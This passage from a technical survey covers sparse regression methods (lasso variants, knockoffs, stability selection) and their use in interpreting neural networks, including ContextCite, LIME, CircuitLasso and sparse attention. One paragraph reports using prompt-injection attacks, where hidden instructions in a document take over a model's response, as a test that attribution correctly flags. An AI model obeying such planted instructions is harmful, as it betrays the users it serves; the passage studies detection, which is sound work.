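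The method depends heavily on the first estimate. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more variables than observations. Zou suggests ridge regression for that case, but leaves open whether the guarantee still holds. A lasso can also provide the first estimate, but any coefficient it sets to zero then gets an infinite penalty weight, so a λ above 0.7 in that first lasso would permanently exclude x₁ and x₂. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* warns that theoretical results that hold the true coefficients fixed while n grows can misrepresent how such an estimator behaves.

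Nonconvex penalties reduce the shrinkage in a single fit. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) charges

λ|β| − β²/(2b) for |β| up to bλ, and a constant bλ²/2 beyond that

so the first bit of a coefficient costs as much as under the lasso, and enlarging a coefficient beyond bλ costs nothing. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) has a similar shape. If bλ is below 1 in the example, x₁ and x₂ can keep their full coefficients of 1, and reducing them to make room for x₃ saves nothing.

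The drawback is that the objective may have several minima. With b = 3 and λ = 0.3, the true coefficients give a value of 0.27, but x₃ alone, with a coefficient of 1.2, is also a local minimum, with a value of 0.415. At that minimum, the true variables' correlation with the errors is 0.28, less than λ, so no small change lowers the objective, and an algorithm that starts nearby will stay there. Once b exceeds about 6.6, the loss curves upward more than the penalty curves downward, and only one minimum remains. With b = 7 and λ = 0.1, that minimum is at the true coefficients.

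Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, prove a general result of this kind for penalties that level off, such as SCAD and MCP. With high probability, every point where an algorithm could settle has the correct support, again without the irrepresentable condition. The result instead requires that the true coefficients are large enough and that the loss curves upward enough along sparse directions. Correlation can still violate the second requirement, but it has to be stronger than the correlation that makes the lasso fail.

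### Keeping groups together

The lasso also tends to keep one member of a correlated group and drop the rest, and some remedies address this problem instead. Zou and Hastie (2003) proposed the elastic net in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Elastic Net, with Applications to Microarrays*. It adds a ridge penalty, which is on the squared coefficients, to the lasso's L1 penalty. When two words always occur together, the L1 penalty doesn't determine how the weight is split between their coefficients, but the ridge penalty is lowest when the two are equal, so both words stay. This is useful if both words matter, but it is harmful if one is a proxy, because the proxy stays in the model.

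Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, explain that the ridge term inflates the diagonal of the covariance table, which makes the correlations smaller by comparison. The extra shrinkage nevertheless gives x₃ more weight, raising its coefficient from 0.07 to 0.27 when λ = 0.1 and the ridge term is 0.05 Σⱼβⱼ². In a simulation by Hussami and Tibshirani with eight variables, half of them irrelevant, the elastic net had a median false-positive score of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the lasso. Ridge regression, which drops no variables, also scored 0.50.

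The elastic net has its own irrepresentable condition, which Jia and Yu (2010) study in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p≫n*. *The adaptive Gril estimator with a diverging number of parameters* (2013) reports that they showed this condition is weaker than the lasso's. The condition still fails in the three-variable example, whatever the size of the ridge penalty.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the lasso selects in more than a chosen share of them. This removes variables that were selected only by chance. It can't remove a proxy that the lasso selects consistently, such as x₃. At λ = 1, with plenty of data, the lasso selects x₃ in almost every half and x₁ and x₂ in almost none.

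Near-copies cause the opposite error. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider an important variable observed only through two equally good noisy measurements. They prove that, as the measurements become more alike, the lasso tends to select one or the other with equal probability. Each is therefore selected about half the time, while a less important variable with no near-copy can be selected almost every time. In their simulation with ten such measurements, each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable, many weaker variables ranked above all ten.

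They count how often the lasso selects any member of a cluster, then average the members. This requires knowing or estimating the clusters, and it identifies a cluster without showing which member matters. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) instead weights the L1 penalty using a correlation-adjusted ranking of the variables' predictive power. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) transforms the design matrix to make its columns uncorrelated, then applies the lasso. Both methods aim to make selections more stable, which is a different goal from excluding a proxy that the lasso selects consistently.

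### Knockoffs: counting how often fakes win

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2015) take another approach. They accept that some selected variables will be wrong and try to limit the proportion that are. Their method makes a fake copy of each variable, called a knockoff, without using y. The knockoff of x₃ has the same correlations with x₁ and x₂ as x₃ does, and the knockoffs correlate with one another as the originals do. Ideally, each knockoff differs as much as possible from its original.

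The lasso is then fitted to the original variables and their knockoffs together. Each original variable gets a score, such as the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. A variable that matters should usually score above zero, while an irrelevant one is equally likely to score above or below it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive scores belong to irrelevant variables. If 40 variables score at least t and 3 score −t or lower, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The method selects the variables that score at least t, using the smallest t that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit.

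Knockoffs handle the proxy in the example. The knockoff of x₃ is as good a stand-in for x₁ and x₂ as x₃ is, so the lasso is as likely to favor the knockoff as x₃ itself. The method doesn't need an irrepresentable condition. But because of the 1 in the formula, a limit of 10% requires at least ten selections, so with three variables the method would select nothing.

The original version assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise and at least twice as many observations as variables. A later version allows any relation between inputs and output, but requires the joint distribution of the inputs, which people usually have to estimate. Strong correlation between inputs also weakens the method, because the copies become so similar to their originals that true variables are hard to distinguish from them. In the example, the simplest construction produces copies that correlate at 0.70 with their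 originals, and this correlation approaches 1 as x₃ gets closer to being an exact combination of x₁ and x₂.

All of these remedies work only if the true variables are in the data. If nobody recorded x₁, the best linear prediction of y from x₂ and x₃ would give x₃ a coefficient of 0.94. x₃ would then belong to the support by the statistical definition, and a correct selection method would keep it.

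### Comparing the methods on correlated designs

Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021), in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*, tested five estimators in more than 28 million fits. They used 500 variables, 80 correlation patterns, between 2 and 16 observations per variable, and true models ranging from very sparse to completely dense. For each estimator, they chose λ in five ways, including cross-validation and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of log(n) for every variable kept.

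The table gives their results for sparse true models. Each number is how far selection accuracy fell short of the best any estimator could have achieved under the same conditions, so lower is better.

| Method | Strong signal, 16 observations per variable | Medium signal, 2 per variable | Weak signal, 4 per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, cross-validation | 35.2 | 22.7 | 18.2 |
| Lasso, BIC | 18.4 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
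| Elastic net, BIC | 25.1 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| SCAD, cross-validation | 9.4 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| SCAD, BIC | 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| MCP, BIC | 1.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The method of choosing λ mattered about as much as the penalty. The lasso with cross-validation, probably the most common combination in practice, was among the worst, as the theory in the previous section suggests. For dense models, where missing a true variable is the greater danger, the elastic net did better than it does here. The study included no designs with more variables than observations, so it provides little evidence about that case.

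Kumar and colleagues found that stronger correlation raised the rate of missed variables but hardly changed the rate of false selections, which depended mainly on the estimator. The rate of missed variables began to rise at about the same level of difficulty for every method. Beyond a similar level, falsely selected variables also got large coefficients, sometimes five to ten times the average true coefficient in dense, noisy models. Dropping the smallest coefficients works when correlations are milder, but beyond that level it would discard true variables and keep false ones.

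### Penalties on a neural network's input weights

In a neural network, one input usually feeds many hidden units, so it has a whole group of weights instead of one coefficient. The group lasso adds up the lengths of these groups:

λ Σⱼ √(w₁ⱼ² + w₂ⱼ² + …)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to hidden unit i. As the lasso does with single coefficients, this penalty can hold all of an input's weights at exactly zero. The network then can't depend on that input. The converse is less certain, because later layers may cancel the effect of an input whose weights are not zero.

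When the penalty covers only the first layer, the later weights must be limited too. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, halving every weight and bias in the first layer and doubling the next layer's weights would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the network's outputs.

LassoNet, by Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2021), adds a direct linear path from inputs to output to a neural network, with a coefficient θⱼ for each input j and an L1 penalty on these coefficients. No first-layer weight of input j may exceed M|θⱼ| in absolute value, where M is chosen in advance. When θⱼ reaches zero, input j also drops out of the nonlinear part. Setting M to zero gives the ordinary lasso, so the method can inherit the lasso's trouble with x₃.

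The irrepresentable condition applies to these networks only in such linear special cases. The closest general result is in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020), which studies an adaptive group lasso. This method fits a group lasso, then refits with a penalty on each input that is inversely proportional to the length of its weight vector in the first fit, as Zou does for single coefficients. For a wide class of networks, Dinh and Ho prove that the probability of selecting exactly the relevant inputs tends to 1 as the amount of data grows. They assume that a network of the same form generated the data, and their result applies to the best-fitting weights, which training may not find. The method identifies the inputs that were used to generate the labels, and another network may use different ones.

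### Sparse in which coordinates?

Everything so far takes the list of variables as given. Suppose someone replaces x₁ and x₂ by their scaled sum and difference:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

These variables contain the same information and are again uncorrelated with variance 1. But y is now 1.41u, so the support has one member instead of two. The proxy's correlation with u is 0.85, which is below 1, so the irrepresentable condition holds and the lasso selects u alone. The lasso's penalty depends on how the variables are written down, so its predictions differ between the two versions, whereas ordinary least squares would make identical predictions in both.

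In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) re-estimated three published economics studies that use sparse methods to choose control variables, changing only details that don't affect least squares. A study of abortion and crime had 294 independent controls and about 3 trillion ways to drop redundant columns. Depending on which columns were dropped, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109, with standard errors of about 0.1. In a study of voting, changing the reference category of variables such as occupation moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error. In the other two studies, subtracting a different constant from variables before squaring them and multiplying them together moved some estimates by up to 1.3 standard errors.

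Kolesár and colleagues also calculate how likely an arbitrary coding is to be sparse. If a rule is sparse in one set of coordinates and those coordinates are rotated at random, the probability that it stays even approximately sparse falls roughly as p^(−p/4), where p is the number of variables. For 50 variables, that is below 10⁻²¹. Some recodings are easier to allow for. For example, a group penalty can make the choice of reference category irrelevant. But a smooth effect of age might be sparse in polynomials, step functions or waves, and they conclude that researchers need a reason from the subject matter to prefer one.

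## Sparse regression on a fixed network

A researcher who fits a lasso to a trained network keeps the network's weights fixed. The outcome y is a number the network computes, such as the probability of a particular answer, and the columns of X describe parts of the input or the activity of internal units. Unlike an economist with historical records, the researcher can run the system again on any input they choose.

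Sparse regression on a fixed network is as close as interpretability comes to the setting of the lasso theorems, but the error term w in y = Xβ + w has a different meaning. A frozen network computes the same output probabilities every time it gets the same input, so w is the part of the network's computation that a weighted sum can't reproduce, rather than random noise. Unlike random noise, this error averages out as observations accumulate only if it is uncorrelated with the columns of X, which depends on how the investigator obtained those columns.

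Suppose that an internal unit computes max(0, x₁), and that another recorded unit, x₃, always happens to equal |x₁|. Since

max(0, x₁) = ½x₁ + ½|x₁|

a regression on recorded activations fits perfectly with a coefficient of ½ for each, although the unit ignores x₃ entirely. The error needs no penalty and persists with unlimited data. If the investigator instead sets x₃ at random, independently of x₁, its coefficient falls to zero.

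### Removing parts at random

Take a prompt made of several passages and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether it stays. Let sⱼ be +1 if passage j stays and −1 if it goes. The network's output f then has an exact expansion in products of these numbers:

f = F₀ + Σ Fⱼsⱼ + Σ Fᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + …

Products of two or more sⱼ are interactions, which a linear model leaves out. When independent fair coin flips decide which passages are removed, every product in the expansion is uncorrelated with every other. The interactions then resemble noise in the way that matters most here, because their average product with any sⱼ shrinks towards zero as the number of random removals grows. The columns are also uncorrelated with one another, so the irrepresentable quantity q is zero for every irrelevant passage. The theorems don't apply exactly, because they assume errors that are independent of the design,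 and the interactions are only uncorrelated with it. But any correlation that could lead the regression to select a proxy arises only by chance.

The lasso then recovers the passages with a nonzero Fⱼ, which is half the average effect of including passage j over all combinations of the other passages. A dependency is a part that changes the output when it alone is changed. The recovered passages can therefore differ from the dependencies, as they do here for passages A and B, with an output that is normally 0 or 1.

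| How the output depends on A and B | Effect of removing A from the full prompt | Average effect of A under random removal |
|---|---|---|
| The two add up | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | ½ |
| High with both or neither, low with one | 1 | 0 |

Random removal helps with the problem of backup parts because it finds both passages when either is enough, which removing one at a time fails to do. It fails in the last row because A raises the output when B is present and lowers it by the same amount when B is absent.

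### LIME and ContextCite

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions of any classifier. LIME describes an input by which of its recognisable parts are present, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It generates thousands of variants with some parts removed, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then uses the lasso to select K parts and fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares, which avoids the lasso's shrinkage.

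LIME also chooses at random how many words each variant keeps, so a variant that keeps one word is more likely to keep others. Before LIME weights the variants, any two columns have a correlation of about ⅓. When all correlations are equal and positive, the irrepresentable condition holds for any number of relevant words and any signs, but the margin can be small. For ten relevant words that all push the prediction the same way, q is 0.83.

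Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds what a classifier uses by training sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. With 15,000 variants per review and K set to 10, LIME found more than 90% of the used words on average, for both kinds of classifier and on two sets of product reviews. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The score measures only the share of used words that LIME found, so it doesn't penalize LIME for filling the rest of its list of ten with words the classifier ignores.

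LIME can also reveal proxies that a classifier has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The explanation of a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. Before seeing such explanations, 12 of 27 people with some machine learning training mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The explanation was correct because the classifier relied on snow, even though snow is only a proxy for wolves.

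ContextCite applies the same idea to language models that answer questions from supplied documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find the sentences that lead a model to its response, whether or not those sentences support it. The method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Flip a coin for each sentence and delete those that lose.
3. Run the model on what is left, compute the probability p of the original response, and record log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than p does.
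4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 32 to 256 times, and fit a lasso to the results. The coefficients are the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 ablations were enough for 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response. That is fewer observations than variables, but it agrees well with Wainwright's threshold for independent Gaussian columns, which is about 21 observations for two relevant variables among 98 and about 31 for three. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue more generally that the number of ablations needs to grow in proportion to k log(p) for k relevant sentences among p. They checked that k is usually small by removing sentences one at a time and counting those that changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more.

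With only 32 ablations, the columns are uncorrelated only on average. Two columns of coin flips typically correlate at about 0.18 in either direction, and the largest correlation among the 4,753 pairs of sentences is usually between 0.6 and 0.7. At that level, the mutual coherence bound would guarantee recovery only if a single sentence were relevant. These chance correlations shrink as the investigator runs more ablations, unlike correlations that come from the data.

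Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences from the full context and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, textual similarity and the removal of single sentences.

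Another test had a known right answer because it used attacks in which instructions hidden in a document take over the model's response. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Meta's Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. In one apparent miss from a smaller test on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the model refused to summarize an article about a lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who burned himself to death. The model refused even without the planted text, so the lasso was probably right, and the investigators were wrong to assume that the planted text caused the refusal.

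### Are the ablated inputs too strange?

Deleting a sentence can change what the remaining ones mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The second sentence's coefficient therefore reflects both the loss of its own information and the change in the third sentence's meaning. Removing larger units, such as paragraphs, should reduce the problem, and removing single words makes it worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that word scores predicted the effects of ablations less well than sentence scores did, and they suggest that one reason is the stronger dependencies between words.

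The ablated contexts also differ greatly from the full context. With 98 sentences, a random ablation keeps 49 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so practically none of them resembles the full context. LIME's weighting is meant to correct for this by giving variants more influence the closer they are to the original. ContextCite drops the weighting, so its coefficients describe average behaviour on contexts with about half the sentences missing. Still, removing its top-scoring sentences from the full context lowers the response's probability more than removing those chosen by Kernel SHAP, a weighted alternative. The scores are therefore at least accurate enough to find the most influential sentences in the full context.

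The general objection that a network's behavior on inputs it would never receive is of little interest is weaker here than in risk management, because the aim is to learn what this network uses, and text with missing sentences is still fairly ordinary. Images with greyed-out patches and text with masked words are less ordinary, and some of the measured effect may come from the mask itself. The parts available to the regression may also not be the ones that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro.

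### When parts interact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences repeat the same fact, because the response then changes only if all of them are removed. Each ablation removes each sentence with probability one half, so it removes both of two copies a quarter of the time, all of five copies one time in 32, and all of ten copies one time in 1,024. With ten copies, a run of 32 ablations has about a 3% chance of including one that removes them all, so the lasso will normally give every sentence a weight of zero.

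They recommend holding back a few ablations to check the fitted model's predictions, which is a good test for most kinds of nonlinearity. It wouldn't help with the ten copies, because the held-out ablations would almost never remove all ten either. The result would also look the same if the model had learned the answer in training and did not use the context. Running the model once with no context would distinguish the two cases.

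Other interactions are more common, such as the one in a film review discussed in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive weight, even though the two are positive only in combination. SPEX searches for interactions directly. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that a few large terms in the expansion can be decoded, much as a receiver decodes a message from a noisy signal. On long inputs it predicted the effects of random masking up to 20% better than methods without interactions, but it needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts.

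Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by a factor of ten. They fit boosted decision trees, a standard method for nonlinear prediction, to randomly masked inputs and extracted the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, their method predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso did. As they added more masks, the lasso's accuracy levelled off while the trees' kept improving. This would be expected if the lasso's remaining error comes from nonlinearity, since extra masks remove chance correlations but don't enable a linear model to represent interactions.

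A lasso can predict imperfectly and still select the right parts. It misses a part only when the part's average effect is close to zero, as in the last row of the table above. Butler and colleagues provide some evidence that such parts are unusual. They took the largest terms in the expansion for 20 inputs from two tasks and checked, for each interaction, whether the terms with one part fewer were also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were. Parts that matter in combination therefore also tend to matter separately, so the lasso has a chance of finding them. Still, removing the parts that ProxySPEX picked changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing the lasso's picks.

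Other recent work keeps the linear model but changes how subsets are sampled or which units of text are scored. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) chooses each new subset of passages using current estimates of which ones matter, and reports up to 30% fewer runs for equal or better quality. Passages are then no longer included by independent coin flips, so the argument that interactions average out doesn't automatically apply. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a version of ContextCite for individual tokens, with the same lasso and the same λ of 0.01. For long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) reports sub-optimal results for LIME and ContextCite when tracing an output back to the texts behind it.

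Fitting a lasso to random samples also makes the explanation uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues about LIME. Repeating the fit with new samples shows how much of the list of selected parts is due to chance, but it won't reveal a part whose average effect is zero.

### Recorded activations

Random removal requires a run of the network for every row of the design. Yin and colleagues avoid most of this cost with CircuitLasso, which uses activations recorded on ordinary inputs. If X has one row for each internal unit and one column for each input (the transpose of the designs above), the method minimises

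‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

where Aᵢⱼ is the coefficient of unit i in predicting unit j, and the first term is the total squared error. Units can be neurons, attention heads or SAE latents. The method fixes Aᵢⱼ at zero unless unit i comes earlier in the network's order of computation, which leaves a separate lasso for each unit on all the units before it. Each nonzero coefficient becomes a connection in the proposed circuit.

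The order of computation determines the direction of every connection, so the method doesn't have to learn it from data. But the order doesn't distinguish a true input from another early unit that is active at the same times, such as x₃ in the max(0, x₁) example.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Sixteen tasks are synthetic, and the other is to continue a sentence with the right name. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and with a more accurate version called EAP-ig. The main measure is the structural Hamming distance, the total number of missed and spurious connections. The middle columns cover only the synthetic tasks.

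| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Spurious connections per task | Missed connections per task | Share of true connections found | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 30% | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49% | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 40% | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast, but neither of them does well, and nor does EAP. On the 16 synthetic circuits, the average distance from the true circuit is 2.3 for CircuitLasso, 2.2 for EAP-ig and 3.1 for EAP. The circuits have 3.3 connections on average, so a method that reported no connections would have a distance of 3.3. CircuitLasso found none of the true connections in four of the 16 circuits.

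Missed connections make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. A strict L1 penalty tends to produce this pattern, as it did in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation, although the two gradient-based methods also missed far more connections than they falsely reported. The low number of spurious connections is encouraging, but circuits of two to eight connections contain few potential proxies compared with thousands of latents recorded on natural text.

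Real networks usually have no known circuit to compare with, and agreement with an intervention-based method is weak evidence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models using EAP-ig and a related method, relevance patching. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of the attention heads and larger blocks that appeared in either, while circuits that EAP-ig found for two different tasks shared 56%.

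Yin and colleagues choose not to rely on theorems about when regression can identify causal structure. Those theorems require that the data include every common cause, the errors be independent noise, and the relations have the assumed form. In a transformer, signals bypass the units in the regression, SAEs leave out part of the activation, and the error is what Yin and colleagues call linearization error, which may well correlate with the inputs. They present the circuit as a summary of the strongest linear dependencies among the recorded units.

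They argue that a true dependency will generally have a nonzero coefficient even when the relation is nonlinear. That seems right, and it supports using the method to identify candidate dependencies. But it doesn't rule out proxies, because a correlated unit that the network ignores can have a nonzero coefficient for the same reason.

### From "hunger" to "-self"

A link that Yin and colleagues call spurious shows how the regression might select a proxy. They recorded the SAE latents of GPT-2 small, 32,768 at each layer, on 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications. CircuitLasso connected the hunger latent at layer 11 to the "-self" latent at layer 12. One of the sentences they use to label the latents, "He said that himself was hungry", contains both concepts. The method averages each latent over all the words of a sentence before fitting, so two latents can look related even if they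 respond to different words and no information passes between them.

They judged this edge by the meaning of the two concepts. A direct test would change the hunger latent at layer 11 and check whether the "-self" latent responds at layer 12. They did run two kinds of ablation on whole circuits. One removed latents from GPT-2 itself and gave results comparable to those of Marks and colleagues' intervention-based method. The other removed edges by setting their coefficients to zero in the fitted linear model. This shows which edges the linear model depends on, but not whether GPT-2 has them.

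A natural compromise is to use the lasso to select candidate connections and then test each one by intervention. Katende (2025) analyses this two-step procedure for an analogous problem in *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery*, where sparse regression selects the terms of a differential equation from measurements. A term can improve the fit because it correlates with others, so Katende deletes each selected term, solves the equation again and measures how much the solution changes. This recovers exactly the terms that matter if the first step missed none of them and the measured effects are accurate enough to place each term on the correct side of the chosen cut-off.

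CircuitLasso missed 60% of the true connections on the synthetic tasks. Deletion tests can't restore these, because they only remove spurious connections from those the lasso proposed. A smaller λ is therefore better for someone who plans to test every candidate, even though it produces more false candidates.

### Regressions on labels

The last step of the GPT-2 circuit is a regression that predicts a human label, whether linguists judged the sentence acceptable, from the final layer's latents. It describes how the latents relate to the label and doesn't use GPT-2's own output. The latents predict the label only weakly. Accuracy on test sentences was 72.8% with the best λ and still 69.1% with the strongest penalty, which reduced the summed size of the coefficients from about 9,258 to 0.5.

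The same step works much better on the occupation biographies, where the goal is to find which latents a biased classifier uses. Yin and colleagues averaged the latents at one layer over each biography and fitted an L1-penalized classifier to the male professors and female nurses. They ranked the latents by coefficient, inspected the top ones by hand, and set those that represented gender to zero. The table gives the percentage of professions predicted correctly on the balanced test set. SHIFT is Marks and colleagues' method, which picks latents by their estimated effect on a classifier.

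| Model | No correction | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | SHIFT, retrained | CircuitLasso, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 96.0 | 96.9 |

On Pythia-70M, the corrected classifier's answers agreed with gender 50.1% of the time, about what chance would give, compared with 87.4% for the uncorrected classifier. On the largest model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select latents and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting the latents.

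The lasso is the classifier here, so the classifier depends on these gender latents almost by definition. The experiment shows that a biased classifier is easy to correct when it has sparse coefficients on readable latents. It provides no evidence that a lasso can find what some other classifier uses, which is the harder problem that SHIFT addresses.

On the Gemma models, retraining mattered more than the choice between the two methods. After the gender latents were removed, a new classifier trained on the same biased labels reached about 95%, so the other latents carried plenty of information about profession. The first classifier had hardly used that information because gender already predicted the training labels perfectly.

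*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) selects SAE latents using knockoffs, the fake copies that estimate how many selections are false. Enkhbayar recorded latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, made a knockoff of each, and fitted an L1-penalized classifier to all 1,024 columns. With the share of false selections limited to 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

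If the guarantee holds, false selections should make up no more than 10% of the list on average, or about 13 of 129. A selection is false if the latent adds no information about the human label beyond what the other 511 provide. The calculation doesn't use Pythia's output, so a latent could be selected without affecting anything the network does later. Enkhbayar concedes that the association need not be causal, but also describes the selected latents as genuine computational features, which the design can't show. Using Pythia's own predictions as the outcome would give better evidence, although a latent could still be selected because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that the study left out.

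The guarantee is doubtful here because it requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff leave the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero, while SAE latents often are. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on about 5% of the inputs, which makes it easy to tell apart from its knockoff.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. But knockoffs limit false selections, not missed ones, and strong correlation between latents makes it easier to miss one that tracks sentiment.

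## Sparse attention

Sparse attention makes selection part of the network's own computation, unlike a lasso fitted to a trained network, which leaves the network unchanged. The network gives a weight to each position in its input and sets some of those weights to exactly zero. In ordinary text classifiers, a word with zero weight can still affect the output through other positions, so the nonzero weights don't mark every possible dependency. Some newer designs try to block those other routes. If they succeed, the nonzero weights do mark every possible dependency, and nobody needs to fit a separate explanation.

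### From scores to weights

An attention layer computes a score zᵢ for each position i, then converts the scores into weights pᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Softmax does this with exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentials are always positive, so the weights are too. The same weights also minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

and this form shows what keeps them off zero. The slope of p log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so raising a weight slightly above zero always lowers the total, however low the score.

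Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, picks the weights nearest to the scores by minimising

Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

The slope at zero is now finite, so a weight can stay there. The solution is pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − t), where the threshold t makes the weights add up to 1. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, also use an extension called sparsegen, which subtracts a term that rewards concentrated weights. In its simplest form it minimises

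Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)² − λ Σᵢ pᵢ²

λ can be any number below 1, and larger values give sparser weights. This is equivalent to dividing every score by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax, so λ = 0 gives sparsemax.

| Formula | Weight for a score of 1 | Weight for a score of 0.6 | Weight for a score of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
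| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lasso treats uncorrelated variables in much the same way, moving each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stopping if it reaches zero. But the theorems on support recovery don't carry over to attention, because they assume that the design stays fixed during fitting, whereas training a network changes both the scores and the vectors that the weights multiply. An L1 penalty on the attention weights would have no effect, since they are nonnegative and always add up to 1.

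### Why a zero weight does not exclude a word

The layer's output is the weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ, the hidden state at position i, is the list of numbers that earlier layers computed there. A zero weight removes hᵢ from the sum, but information about word i may still reach the output through other hidden states.

How much a hidden state contains about other words depends on the earlier layers. An LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, processes a text word by word and updates a running summary, so each hidden state depends on all the words so far. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text backwards. In "not good", the hidden state at "good" can include the negation. The attention layer can then put all its weight on "good" while the output still depends on "not".

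Transformers use attention to mix information from different words. If word 3 affects position 2 in the first layer, and position 2 affects position 1 in the second, then word 3 affects position 1 even though the direct attention weight between them is zero in both layers.

Meister and colleagues measured the mixing in bidirectional LSTMs and two-layer transformers trained on three text classification datasets. IMDb and SST contain film reviews classified by sentiment, and 20News contains texts classified by topic. For each hidden state, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each word influences it, then computed the entropy of these influences. They normalised the entropy so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence.

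| Network and attention formula | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word text, an entropy of 0.46 corresponds to equal influence from about 11 words, and 0.93 to about 138. No row comes close to one word per hidden state. Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage a network to mix words more. These numbers don't support that, since sparsemax has slightly lower entropy in five of the six comparisons.

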